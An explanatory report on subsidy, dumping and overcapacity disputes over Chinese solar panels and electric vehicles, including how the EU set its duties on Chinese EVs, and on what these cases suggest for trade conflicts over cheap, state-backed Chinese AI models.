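# What subsidy disputes over solar panels and electric vehicles predict for state-backed AI

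## What a subsidy dispute is, and what state-backed AI means

A subsidy dispute is a conflict between governments over imports whose low prices domestic producers blame on state support. The importing government investigates, and if it finds against the exporters, it can charge an extra import duty. Sometimes it settles for a quota or an agreed minimum price instead. The United States and the European Union have fought such disputes with China over many goods, including solar panels and, more recently, electric vehicles. The United States first imposed extra duties on Chinese solar panels in 2012.

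In 2026 American politicians began to talk about Chinese artificial intelligence in much the same way. Chinese developers offer language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for far less than their leading American rivals charge, and American companies have adopted them. According to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in July that the government was taking "a very close look" at how China spreads its AI. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likened models built on stolen American technology to counterfeit goods. In November two Republican committee chairmen wrote that the "United States has seen this movie before" in the foreword to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China.

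It depends partly on which earlier imports one has in mind. The chairmen cited network equipment from Huawei and ZTE and drones from DJI, cheap products that Washington later restricted on security grounds. Leia Wang, who studies Chinese technology finance, makes the comparison with solar panels and electric cars in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Wang argues that state funds draw many firms into the same few sectors, that the firms' near-identical products set off a price war, and that the survivors then look for customers abroad. Some Chinese officials seem to fear the first part of that sequence too. Fortune (2025) reported that Zhang Kailin, of China's main planning agency, had promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, and it linked the promise to a wish not to repeat the surplus capacity in electric vehicles.

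### Four explanations for a low price

Public debate often mixes up several accusations. In its magazine, the online retailer Galaxus accused China of "AI dumping", arguing that Chinese models are free to download, cost a fraction of the best American ones and copy existing technology. But in trade law, dumping means exporting at a price below the exporter's own home price or costs, not below a foreign rival's price. To separate the accusations, suppose that an imported car arrives in Europe at €18,000, while a similar European car sells for €25,000.

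The simplest explanation is an ordinary cost advantage. The maker has cheaper batteries, a larger factory or better engineers, so €18,000 covers the full cost of the car and a normal profit, and the maker charges the same price at home. European producers may suffer badly, but nobody has traded unfairly.

Another explanation is a subsidy, which is a government's financial contribution that gives a firm a benefit it could not get on the market. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, the contribution can be a grant, a loan, an injection of capital, a loan guarantee, a tax credit, or goods and services other than general infrastructure. The contribution must also confer a benefit. If a state bank lends to the carmaker at 2% when commercial banks would charge 6%, the benefit is the interest saved. If the state bank also charges 6%, the loan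 is still a contribution but not a subsidy. Suppose cheap loans and land save the carmaker €2,000 on a car that would otherwise have cost €20,000.

A firm is dumping when it exports a product at a price below its home-market price, or below full cost plus a normal profit. It can do this without any government involvement. A carmaker that charges €21,000 for a car at home and €18,000 for the same car in Europe is dumping by €3,000. If the home price is not a reliable guide, investigators can calculate a substitute by adding overheads and profit to the cost of production. The treaties do not prohibit dumping itself. As the WTO's *Anti-dumping* page explains, the rules cover only how governments respond to it.

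The last explanation is overcapacity, which means capacity to produce more than can be sold at prices that cover costs. Suppose the car's full cost is €20,000. Of that, €15,000 is marginal cost, the cost of making one more car, which includes parts and labour. The other €5,000 pays for the factory, an expense the maker has whether or not it builds the car. A maker with a half-empty plant that sells the car for €18,000 loses €2,000 against full cost, but is still €3,000 better off than if it had not built the car. So a firm with surplus capacity has a reason to sell below full cost, and if it does so abroad it is dumping, even if it has received no state money.

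People disagree more about overcapacity than about the other terms. *Lessons from trade tensions targeting "overcapacity" in China's cleantech industry* (Yao, 2024) contrasts two usages. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, meant capacity that China's own market could not absorb, which led to exports at depressed prices. Chinese companies replied that they plan for world demand, and that exports are not a sign of excess. Bob Savic, a trade adviser writing in Asia Times, argues similarly that world production of electric cars grew by more than a quarter in 2025, to almost 22 million, and that foreigners evidently want the Chinese ones. The Chinese side has a point about exports, since by Yellen's measure any country that specialises in a product has too much capacity to make it. But growing demand doesn't rule out overcapacity, because capacity can grow faster. The definition in this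 report depends on whether prices cover costs, regardless of where the buyers live.

In practice the explanations overlap. A company may use a subsidy to build a factory that proves too big, then export the surplus below full cost, while also having a real advantage in batteries. The price alone is not enough to determine which of these factors lowered it, or by how much. Savic notes that the European Commission found Chinese electric cars to be subsidised and much cheaper than European ones, but these findings do not establish that the subsidy accounts for the whole difference.

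### What an importing country can do

Each accusation has its own legal remedy. A countervailing duty, or anti-subsidy duty, is an extra import duty meant to offset a foreign subsidy, and on the imaginary car it could be up to €2,000. PV Tech's *US finds ‘countervailable subsidies’ of 117.4% behind Chinese PV cell imports* describes a real case, in which the planned duty on solar cells was to match the 117.4% subsidy rate. An anti-dumping duty is meant to offset dumping, so on the car it could be up to €3,000.

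To impose either duty lawfully, the authority must find material injury as well as subsidy or dumping. Material injury means harm to domestic producers, or a threat of it, and the authority must show that the imports caused it. Lost sales, closed plants and falling profits would be typical evidence. The case would fail if European carmakers were thriving, or if they were struggling only because their customers had stopped buying cars altogether.

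A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota against a surge of imports from all sources. Unlike the two duties, it requires no finding of unfair trade, but the injury must be "serious", whereas the duties require only "material" injury (WTO, 2026). The quota on hybrid cars that the EU adopted in November 2026 is a provisional safeguard, so Japan, Türkiye and the United Kingdom have shares of it as well as China (Yicai Global, *China Secures EU's Biggest Hybrid Car Import Quota*, 2026).

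Exporters can also bargain for relief from a duty by offering a price undertaking, which is a promise to sell at or above a minimum price. According to EVMagz, the EU and China reached a provisional compromise that lets Chinese carmakers offer such promises in place of duties of 7.8% to 35.3%. Money from a duty goes to the importing country's treasury, while the extra money from a higher minimum price goes to the exporter.

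Pass-through is economists' term for the change in the buyer's price per dollar of tariff. If a $10 tariff raises the price of a panel by $7, pass-through is 70 cents per dollar, and the seller or importer absorbs the other $3.

No duty specifically targets overcapacity, so governments that object to it have either argued a subsidy or dumping case or acted outside these procedures. The United States acted outside them in 2024, when it raised its tariff on Chinese electric vehicles from 25% to 100%. Savic points out that Washington cited "substantial risks of overcapacity" and that the tariff applies whether or not a given car was subsidized.

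| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The United States puts anti-dumping and countervailing duties on Chinese solar cells |
| 2013 | The EU accepts a price undertaking from Chinese solar exporters |
| January 2018 | The United States announces a safeguard tariff on solar cells and panels from nearly all countries |
| September 2018 | The EU lets its duties and minimum prices on Chinese solar panels lapse |
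| October 2023 | The EU opens an anti-subsidy investigation into Chinese battery-electric cars |
| May 2024 | The United States announces the 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles |
| October 2024 | The EU imposes countervailing duties on Chinese battery-electric cars |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap model close to the best American ones; Beijing sets up a national AI investment fund |
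| November 2026 | Two US House committees publish their report on Chinese AI models |
| November 2026 | The EU adopts its quota on hybrid cars, after an October deal with China |

### A language model as a product

An AI developer's product is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how developers train a model by running thousands of specialised processors in parallel for long periods while it learns patterns from huge quantities of text. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model responds. The developer pays for training once per model, before the first customer arrives, much as a carmaker pays for its factory.

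Using the model also costs money. Each token takes processor time and electricity, so developers usually charge by the million tokens, and the marginal cost of a million tokens corresponds to that of one more panel or car. Copying the weights has a separate marginal cost with no real parallel in manufacturing. The weights are a computer file, so one more copy costs next to nothing.

That lets a developer supply a model in two quite different ways. It can keep the weights secret, run the model on its own or rented computers, and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The leading American developers mostly do this. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese developers do this, often alongside an API of their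 own. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as Senator Tom Cotton (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary.

A company that downloads a model pays for computers and power and may owe the developer nothing, although the House committees found that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms. It can also buy tokens from an independent host, which may well be American. In that case an American firm, not a Chinese exporter, sets the price per token of the "Chinese" model, so anyone alleging dumping must first work out whose price is at issue.

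Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also blurs the origin of a model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's answers to train smaller models that are cheaper to run. The House committees say that Chinese developers distilled American models without permission, collecting their outputs through fraudulent accounts. If so, the Chinese models cost less partly because American companies paid for some of the research. This complaint is about intellectual property, and it fits none of the four explanations above very well.

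A price gap alone doesn't reveal its cause, as an example from Luong shows. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though the two had the same score on a composite of capability tests. Some of that fourfold gap could be an ordinary cost advantage, because Moonshot designed its K2 models to use only about 32 billion of their trillion parameters for each token, which saves computation. Some could be subsidy, since three Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Moonshot might also be selling below its full cost, or OpenAI might be charging well above its own.

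### State backing, and how to test the comparison

In this report, state-backed AI means AI development that a government supports with money, computing power, energy, purchases or ownership. China does a good deal of this. Its national fund of January 2025 alone holds 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, by Wang's account. The EU also helps pay for supercomputers that AI start-ups can use, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company, Humain. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that the chairmen who warned about Chinese models also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct government agencies to buy their products. Free computing time would be a subsidy in the sense defined above if those firms would otherwise have paid for it. An agency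 that bought their products at the market price would be backing them without subsidising them. State backing therefore includes more than subsidies, and it does not by itself show that a price is artificially low.

A general resemblance between two industries predicts very little, so the comparison has to identify what caused each outcome in solar panels and vehicles, and whether the same condition is present in AI. Import duties, for example, worked on panels and cars to the extent that they did because physical goods had to pass through customs. Downloaded files don't have to, which is why OODA Loop's brief calls the older measures "tougher" to apply to software that anyone can modify and run locally.

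Other conditions are harder to check. Surplus panels and cars came from factories with nothing else to make, so the equivalent in AI would be idle computing power. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, describes computing power in China as scarce because of foreign restrictions on chipmaking technology. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. Both could be right if the idle centres have the wrong chips or are in the wrong places for the developers who need more computing power. Whether China has a surplus that could lower token prices, as surplus factories lowered panel prices, would then depend on what the idle machines can run.

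## How subsidies led to cheap panels and cars, surplus capacity and consolidation

The surplus of solar and car factories began with local governments competing for plants. Grants, land, credit and rebates for buyers drew many firms into the same business. Output grew, costs fell as firms gained experience, and prices eventually fell further than costs. Weak firms often survived on local support and sold part of their surplus abroad, so closures and mergers came late. This process has gone further in solar panels than in electric cars, and the evidence on panels is much better.

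### Why so many plants

Most of the early Chinese solar firms got little help from the central government. Nahm (2023), in *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China*, traces them to Chinese scientists who had trained abroad, many at the University of New South Wales, and returned to start companies with local government money. The firms bought American and European production equipment, so they did not have to develop the core technology. The central government did not yet subsidise solar installation in China, so they exported more than 90% of what they made, mostly to European countries that subsidised buyers.

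City officials had good reason to want a panel factory, since their promotions depended partly on local growth and employment. State-owned banks supplied the loans, often with a guarantee from the local government or a company it owned. The city got the jobs, while producers everywhere bore the pressure that an extra factory put on prices. A city that held back would have lost the factory without preventing a glut. Firms therefore kept adding capacity after the financial crisis of 2008–09, when European demand had collapsed and the world already had too many panels.

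Beijing introduced subsidies for solar power in China in 2009, mainly to save firms that were close to bankruptcy. Nahm concludes that Beijing was "addressing unintended consequences without fixing their underlying causes". *Worlds Apart*, Rhodium Group's analysis of clean-technology investment, gives Beijing a larger role. It traces the cheap land and loans to the early 2000s, when Beijing chose solar as a strategic sector. Nahm agrees that this designation encouraged local officials and state banks to lend, so the two accounts differ less than they appear to.

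Beijing led the push into electric cars, starting with national subsidies for buyers at home. From 2013 these subsidies helped companies such as CATL, a battery maker, and BYD, which makes both batteries and cars, to grow. From 2018 a credit scheme required a share of each carmaker's output to be electric, so electric-car specialists could sell spare credits to makers of petrol cars. Rhodium adds that Beijing kept foreign firms out of the catalogues that determined who qualified for subsidies. Carmakers in China therefore turned to Chinese batteries rather than Korean or Japanese ones. Provinces contributed grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, state investment funds and industrial parks.

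### How experience lowers costs

Economists often summarise the effect of experience with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ, where n = log₂(Q ÷ Q₀)

C₀ is the unit cost when the industry has made Q₀ units in total, and C is the unit cost once it has made Q. The learning rate, r, is the share by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, and n is the number of doublings. Suppose that a panel costs $1.00 per watt and r is 20%. One doubling brings the cost to 80 cents, two bring it to 64 cents, and three bring it to about 51 cents, when cumulative output is eight times the original. Three more would bring the cost to about 26 cents, but cumulative output would have to reach 64 times the original.

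Solar panel prices fell faster than 20% per doubling of output. World installed capacity, a rough stand-in for cumulative output, grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, or about 7.4 doublings. At 20% per doubling, costs should have fallen by 81%. Panel prices fell by 91%, which would take a rate of about 28%. Part of the difference may be faster learning, and part may be thinner profit margins, because the formula describes costs and the data are prices. Even a good fit would not prove that output caused the savings. Research and cheaper materials could have lowered costs over the same years, and lower prices could have increased output.

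If experience does lower costs, an early subsidy can have lasting benefits, because it brings output forward and other firms can copy what the subsidised ones learn. The curve also suggests that the same subsidy achieves less later, because a young industry can double its cumulative output in a year or two, while a large one needs far more new production to do so. If there aren't enough buyers, some of that production will go unsold.

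### What the solar subsidies bought

The best evidence on whether the subsidies themselves made panels cheap comes from *Ray of Hope?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026). The economists went through China's solar regulations by hand and found 78 city-level policies that offered money. Hefei, for example, promised in 2018 to subsidise new production lines by 12%, and Beijing's city government paid for solar power from local installations. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one policy. They matched these records with data on 1,718 solar manufacturers for 2004 to 2020.

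Cities that subsidise solar probably differ from cities that don't, so comparing them directly would mislead. The economists instead used synthetic difference-in-differences. For each group of cities that adopted subsidies in the same year, they built a comparison group from cities that never did, weighted so that their average followed the same path before adoption. The gap that opens after adoption is the estimated effect. The estimate can still be wrong if something else that helped solar firms, such as a new research laboratory, arrived in the subsidising cities at the same time.

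Patenting by solar firms rose by about 64% in cities that adopted any subsidy, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in the average city. The number of firms, their revenue, production capacity and exports also rose, and the effects on patents and firm numbers were still visible 13 years later. Production subsidies accounted for most of these gains. By the paper's rough conversion, they raised patenting by about 140%, and cities that combined them with innovation subsidies did even better. Subsidies for installing panels had no statistically clear effect on local industry, presumably because a buyer in one city can order panels from another, though they did reduce local pollution.

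The result held when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues weighted patents by how often later patents worldwide cited them. Low-quality patents are a known problem in China, and without this check, cities could have been subsidizing patents of little value. Productivity also rose, and firms filed more patents for improvements to the production process, as one would expect if they were learning by making panels.

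A subsidy that helps one city may hurt another, so the economists built a model of the whole country in which cities take business from each other but also learn from each other. By removing the subsidies from the model, they estimated that local policy accounted for 45% of the growth in innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and 50% of the fall in prices over 2006–2020. Modelled prices fell by half with the subsidies and by a quarter without them. Actual panel prices fell much further, so the 50% applies only to the part of the decline that the model reproduces.

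The economists also estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 counting the value of avoided carbon emissions. By these estimates, China's solar subsidies were a good investment even without the climate benefits, despite the common criticism that industrial policy props up firms that could not survive without it. Foreign buyers also got cheaper panels.

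The $1.65 figure does not settle how much was wasted, for three reasons. First, it measures extra revenue for Chinese makers of energy equipment, after subtracting losses in coal. Revenue overstates the benefit because it includes the cost of workers and materials that could have produced something else. Second, the model sets every solar firm's price 25% above its marginal cost, so it cannot represent a glut in which firms sell at a loss. Third, the data stop in 2020, before the largest wave of construction. Cities that adopted subsidies later seem to have gained less, which the economists attribute to stronger competition and lower margins. If that pattern continued, the average return up to 2020 is of little use for estimating the return on a factory that opened in 2023.

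Subsidies aimed mainly at innovation might have worked better. In the model, spending the same budget this way yields $5.24 per dollar instead of $1.65, because knowledge spreads to other firms. This is a prediction, since no city tried innovation subsidies without production subsidies. It also depends on how far knowledge spreads. When the economists halved that parameter, the gain to electricity users under the innovation-heavy policy fell from 52% to 27%. They expect weaker results in mature industries such as shipbuilding, where there is less left to learn.

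### How much support electric vehicles received

No comparable study covers electric cars, and the published totals for Chinese support include different things. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated the total at about $231 billion for 2009 to 2023. The estimate includes national rebates for buyers, exemption from sales tax, charging stations, research programmes and government purchases of vehicles, but leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit for manufacturers.

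For a trade case, Kennedy's total is a poor guide to how much subsidy an exported car carries. It includes rebates to buyers in China, which help carmakers reach a larger scale but do not directly pay for exported cars. It also omits cheap land and credit, which lower the cost of cars sold both at home and abroad.

Other estimates are wider in scope. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, a survey of Chinese state support, cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on firms in 13 industrial sectors between 2005 and 2019. Support came to 4.5% of the Chinese firms' revenue, against 0.69% for firms based in OECD countries. More than half of the Chinese support was borrowing at below-market rates, which Kennedy's total omits. CSIS has also published a figure of $248 billion, or 1.73% of GDP, for all Chinese industrial policy in 2019 alone, whereas its similar total for electric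 vehicles covers 15 years.

The European Commission investigated particular manufacturers of Chinese battery-electric cars. Its provisional findings of July 2024 identified direct grants, cheap inputs and financing other than loans as the three largest channels of support. Of these estimates, only the Commission's is meant to measure the benefit attached to the imported product, and it depends on what investigators could learn from companies and officials.

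### When prices fall below cost

Investment in China's clean-technology factories grew from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023, according to Rhodium, with solar and the electric-vehicle supply chain each receiving more than a third. Solar companies began production at factories they had announced in 2020–2022 while others were still committing money to new ones. The price of Chinese panels fell by 60% between 2022 and 2024.

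The surplus is easiest to see in polysilicon, the purified silicon that manufacturers make into wafers, then cells, then panels. OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers* puts expected capacity for 2026 at 3.5 million tonnes. Producers made only about 540,000 tonnes in the first half of the year, roughly a third of what they could have made. Market prices had fallen below most producers' cash costs, which include materials, power and wages but not the plant itself.

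Cash cost is close to marginal cost, so a producer that sells below it loses more with every extra tonne. It may still keep producing to hold on to customers, to avoid the expense of stopping and restarting, or to wait for a rival to give up first. Daqo, a large polysilicon maker, lost about 2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) in the first nine months of 2026, yet it raised output by 72.5% over the same period of 2025. It can afford to wait because it had about 11 billion yuan in cash and similar reserves and hardly any debt (陆, 2026, *硅料首份三季报出炉*).

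In *How is innovation competition exacerbating global overcapacity?*, Xu (2025) argues that direct subsidies explain less and less of China's surplus capacity, because Beijing has cut them in many industries and the surplus has remained. Xu puts more weight on the delayed exit of weak firms. Officials fear unemployment and unrest, so they steer loans to firms that would otherwise close. These "zombie" firms keep their capacity in the market and hold down prices for healthier competitors, which then need help too.

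Exports relieve the pressure of surplus capacity for a while. Solar firms still sold 55% of their output abroad in 2013, after four years of national support for the home market. *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China* (Mayr, Musitz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, found a rising share of exports in six Chinese industries, including cars. Together, the six accounted for a disproportionate part of the growth in China's exports to the EU. Ten of the 14 industries studied met the test for overcapacity, which required capacity to outgrow viable demand for more than five years, but the car industry did not. The data cover the car industry as a whole, so they do not show whether there are too many electric car factories.

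### Losses, exits and job cuts

By November 2026, the losses in solar had lasted three years. Longi, one of the largest panel makers, had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts had risen from 57% to 67% of its assets. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026) counted 22 listed companies in the core of the industry, from polysilicon to panels. Nineteen of them lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and the group's combined net loss was 31.4 billion yuan. But of 99 listed solar companies of all kinds, 56 made a profit, and the sector as a whole lost only about 1 billion yuan. Makers of inverters and some suppliers of materials and equipment did well, while losses were concentrated where firms had built the same kind of plant.

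Companies cut jobs early but have been much slower to close capacity. Reuters calculated that five leading firms, including Longi and Trina Solar, shed about 87,000 jobs in 2024, or 31% of their workforce. Rhodium estimates that solar manufacturing investment fell to $16 billion in 2025, 80% below its peak. Companies still had 458 gigawatts of annual cell capacity under construction and had announced another 1,300, on top of the 1,500 already in place. Many of those projects will probably never open, but the figures show that losses had done little to close existing plants.

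The shake-out in electric cars has hit better-known companies. WM Motor sought protection from its creditors in 2023, Jiyue, a joint venture of Geely and Baidu, collapsed in late 2024, and the maker of Neta cars entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. The price war continued, and in May 2025 BYD, the market leader, cut prices on 22 models by up to 34%. Several rivals followed.

Battery makers, unlike panel makers, could turn to storage for electricity grids. Nearly two-thirds of the battery investment announced in China in 2025 was for plants that would serve that market, up from about 15% in 2021. The shift shows that surplus capacity is less of a burden when it can be used to make something else. The shift also restarted expansion, and Rhodium reports that announcements of new battery-cell plants rose by a third in 2025.

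### The campaign against involution

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everybody tries harder without getting ahead. Mayr and colleagues think Beijing worries mainly about the effect of low profits on technological progress and self-sufficiency, rather than about the surplus itself. In solar, the campaign against involution has included limits on new plants, coordinated cuts, rules on prices, and lower tax refunds on exports.

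The government first limited new plants. In 2024 the industry ministry required companies to fund at least 30% of a new solar factory with their own capital and raised efficiency standards. Investment then fell sharply, though companies that were losing billions would have cut back anyway.

Coordination among producers had a more visible effect for a time. In the summer of 2025, the polysilicon price rose by more than 50% in less than a month, according to Li (2026), in *China photovoltaic sector's price discipline sparks antitrust allegations*. The producers also planned to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle around a third of national production. pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) reports that the six firms behind the plan held nearly 2.5 million of the country's 3.2 million tonnes of capacity.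 An agreement was feasible with so few sellers, but funding it was harder. The company they set up in December 2025 had registered capital of 3 billion yuan, according to pv magazine's *China’s first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025).

The scheme in effect moved some of the polysilicon makers' losses to buyers further down the chain, who could not pass on the increase. In the first 11 months of 2025 polysilicon prices rose by 38.9%, but panel prices rose by only 2.3%, according to industry figures in PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns*. The analyst Johannes Bernreuter objected that raising prices while demand was low and stocks were growing encouraged producers to stockpile more.

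In January 2026 China's competition regulator stopped the plan. According to Trivium China (2026), it told the producers not to coordinate output or sales to influence prices, divide up the market according to their contributions to the fund, or exchange information about prices and costs. By late July the price of polysilicon had fallen by more than 40%. The regulator's intervention was probably not the only cause, because new solar installations in China were about 66% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the exceptionally strong first half of 2025.

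The government then replaced the producers' agreement with its own rules, so officials, rather than the six largest producers, now police the minimum price. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes energy limits for factories and a common method of calculating costs, which officials can use to identify sales below cost. In January the regulator had forbidden firms to share their costs, but by July it was enforcing prices against a shared cost standard. In August eight polysilicon makers pledged not to sell, or bid in tenders, below the cost that the common method produces, according to Zhang's *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (2026), in the state-run Global Times.

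A price floor does not create buyers. In mid-August the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that no polysilicon had been sold for two weeks in a row. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News* noted that futures contracts fell well below the current market price after the regulator threatened to act against below-cost sales. Traders may have doubted that the higher price would last.

The energy limits could close plants permanently, but they don't take effect until January 2027. They may change little at first, because much of the capacity that fails to meet them is already idle, according to pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026). The leading producers already comply. The limits would matter more in a recovery, when owners of old plants might otherwise restart them.

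Foreign competitors notice the campaign most directly through its changes to export tax refunds. China, like many countries, refunds value-added tax on exported goods. It cut the refund on solar products from 13% to 9% in December 2024 and abolished it from April 2026. It is also phasing out the refund on batteries by January 2027. Without the refund, an exporter must charge more or earn less on each panel. That discourages the cheapest sales abroad, but more of the surplus may then stay in China and push down prices there.

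Officials have relied more on persuasion than compulsion with carmakers. After BYD discounted its cars in 2025, they summoned the leading manufacturers, and 17 of them promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. The promise addressed slow payment, which had in effect let carmakers finance price cuts with their suppliers' money, but it did not reduce the number of car factories.

### What worked

Coordinated cuts clearly moved a price, but only at the most concentrated stage of the industry and for about half a year. Limits on new investment may have kept the surplus from growing faster. Neither measure had closed much existing capacity by late 2026. Rhodium, using data up to early 2026, judged that the campaign had "fizzled out" as Beijing's new five-year plan again stressed the strategic value of solar, cars and batteries. The measures of July and August suggest that this judgment was premature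 for solar, but officials still have the conflicting aims that Rhodium identified: they want fewer factories, and they want China to keep its lead in all these industries.

The solar companies' results improved in the third quarter of 2026, although Trina's got worse. The six largest manufacturers lost about 25 billion yuan over the first nine months, including roughly 7 billion in the third quarter, according to figures collected in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026). The new pricing rules may have helped, since prices at the main stages of production rose in August. But installations in China also recovered that quarter, to about 38% above a year earlier, and Daqo attributed its smaller loss to higher sales and smaller inventory write-downs.

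Polysilicon producers held about 587,000 tonnes at the end of October, more than six months' supply and more than they had held in July. They planned to make 84,000 tonnes in November, against demand of about 90,000. At that rate, clearing the stock would take around eight years. Clearing it faster would require deeper production cuts, stronger demand or plant closures. Some analysts expect closures to speed up in the first half of 2027, as the loans that paid for the last round of factories fall due and banks have to decide whether to renew them.

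## How an anti-subsidy investigation sets a duty

Since no duty targets surplus capacity itself, a government charging an anti-subsidy duty must identify the state support, calculate how much each exporter gained from it, and express that gain as a percentage of the product's price. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did this for Chinese battery-electric cars between October 2023 and October 2024. Its duties range from 7.8% for Tesla's Shanghai factory to 35.3% for SAIC, a state-owned carmaker, on top of the ordinary 10% tariff. The duties depend on state support, the interest rates and prices that investigators chose for comparison, and how much information each company gave them.

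### Opening the case and choosing the firms

Most anti-subsidy cases begin with a complaint from domestic producers. The European Commission opened its case on Chinese electric cars on its own initiative, which EU law permits in "special circumstances". It cited a surge of cheap imports at a time when European carmakers still had to pay for the move from petrol to electric cars. BYD objected that the circumstances were not special, and that the evidence of subsidy came from media reports, company accounts and earlier cases about other goods. The Commission replied in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2754* (2024) that BYD disputed only how far China's policies bound the industry, not whether they existed. The Commission also withheld the names of the four European producers whose accounts it examined, because it saw a risk of retaliation.

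Twenty-one Chinese groups came forward as exporters, too many to investigate in the time available, so the Commission chose a sample of three (BYD, Geely and SAIC) and examined the year to September 2023. Even this sample required a lot of work. Geely submitted information on more than 120 related companies and hosted investigators for a total of 14 weeks.

Tesla was one of the largest exporters, but the Commission left it out of the sample. Tesla then asked for an individual examination and received the lowest rate. Other companies that cooperated pay 20.7%, an average drawn from the sample, so they would have paid less if the sample had included Tesla. China called the selection biased. The Commission answered that it had also considered the range of models, spare capacity and likely eligibility for subsidies, and that the investigation had confirmed that Tesla was atypical. The last point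 is weak because the Commission made its choice before anyone had measured the subsidies, then used a result of the investigation to defend it.

### From a benefit to a percentage

The basic formula is short:

subsidy rate = benefit ÷ sales

Suppose a state bank lends a carmaker 2 billion yuan at 3% a year when the market benchmark is 8%. The carmaker pays 60 million yuan in interest instead of 160 million, so the benefit is 100 million. If its sales are 4 billion, the subsidy rate is 2.5%.

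The choice of sales figure can affect the rate as much as the size of the benefit does. If investigators decide that the 100 million supported only the company's electric cars, and those cars make up 1 billion of its sales, the rate on them is 10%.

The Commission made a calculation like this for each programme and each company, added the results, and expressed them as a share of the cars' value on arrival at the EU border, including insurance and freight. It then set each duty at the full subsidy rate. In an anti-dumping case, the Commission may set a lower duty if that would be enough to remove the injury, but it does not normally apply that limit to anti-subsidy duties.

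| Support, as % of the cars' value | BYD | Geely | SAIC | Tesla (Shanghai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap loans | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Other cheap financing | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.6 | – |
| Grants | 0.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Cheap land | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Cheap batteries or battery material | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 4.4 |
| Everything else, including tax breaks | 4.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Duty | 17.0 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 7.8 |

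Ordinary loans, the usual textbook example of a subsidy, contributed at most one percentage point. Cheap batteries or battery material were the largest subsidy for all four companies, although much of that support supposedly reached them through private suppliers.

The "everything else" row includes payments under a national scheme for electric cars sold in China. Chinese companies and officials argued that buyers were the real beneficiaries, because the manufacturer deducted the subsidy from the price and later reclaimed it from the government. The European Commission replied that car prices had stayed the same just after the scheme ended, so manufacturers must have been keeping the money. It also spread the benefit over exported cars, reasoning that a company can use cash for anything. The price evidence is suggestive at best, since falling costs or stronger competition could also have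 kept prices from rising.

### How the benchmark drives the result

To measure a benefit, investigators need a market price for comparison. For loans in yuan, the Commission started with the rate Chinese banks quote their best customers and added a risk premium. It considered Chinese credit ratings unreliable, so it lowered all three sampled groups from AAA, the top grade, to B, a grade for companies vulnerable to bad business conditions. It cited BYD's debts, which were 78% of its equity, and compared the electric-car business to a market of start-ups. China contested the ratings, but the link it provided as support in SAIC's case was to the rating of a Latin American confectionery maker.

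The result also depends on how the premium is added. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safe companies borrow at 2% on an undistorted market, risky ones borrow at 5%, and China's base rate is 4%. An absolute premium adds the three-point gap to the base rate, giving a benchmark of 7%. A relative premium multiplies the base rate by 2.5, the ratio of the risky rate to the safe one, giving 10%. On the 2 billion yuan loan above, the subsidy rate is 2% under the first benchmark and 3.5% under the second.

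The Commission used the relative premium, arguing that a gap of a given size means something different when interest rates are 1% than when they are 10%. China called this economically senseless but, according to the Commission, never explained why. There is a reasonable case for China's position, because a lender's expected loss from default does not double just because the base rate does, so there is no obvious reason for the premium to double.

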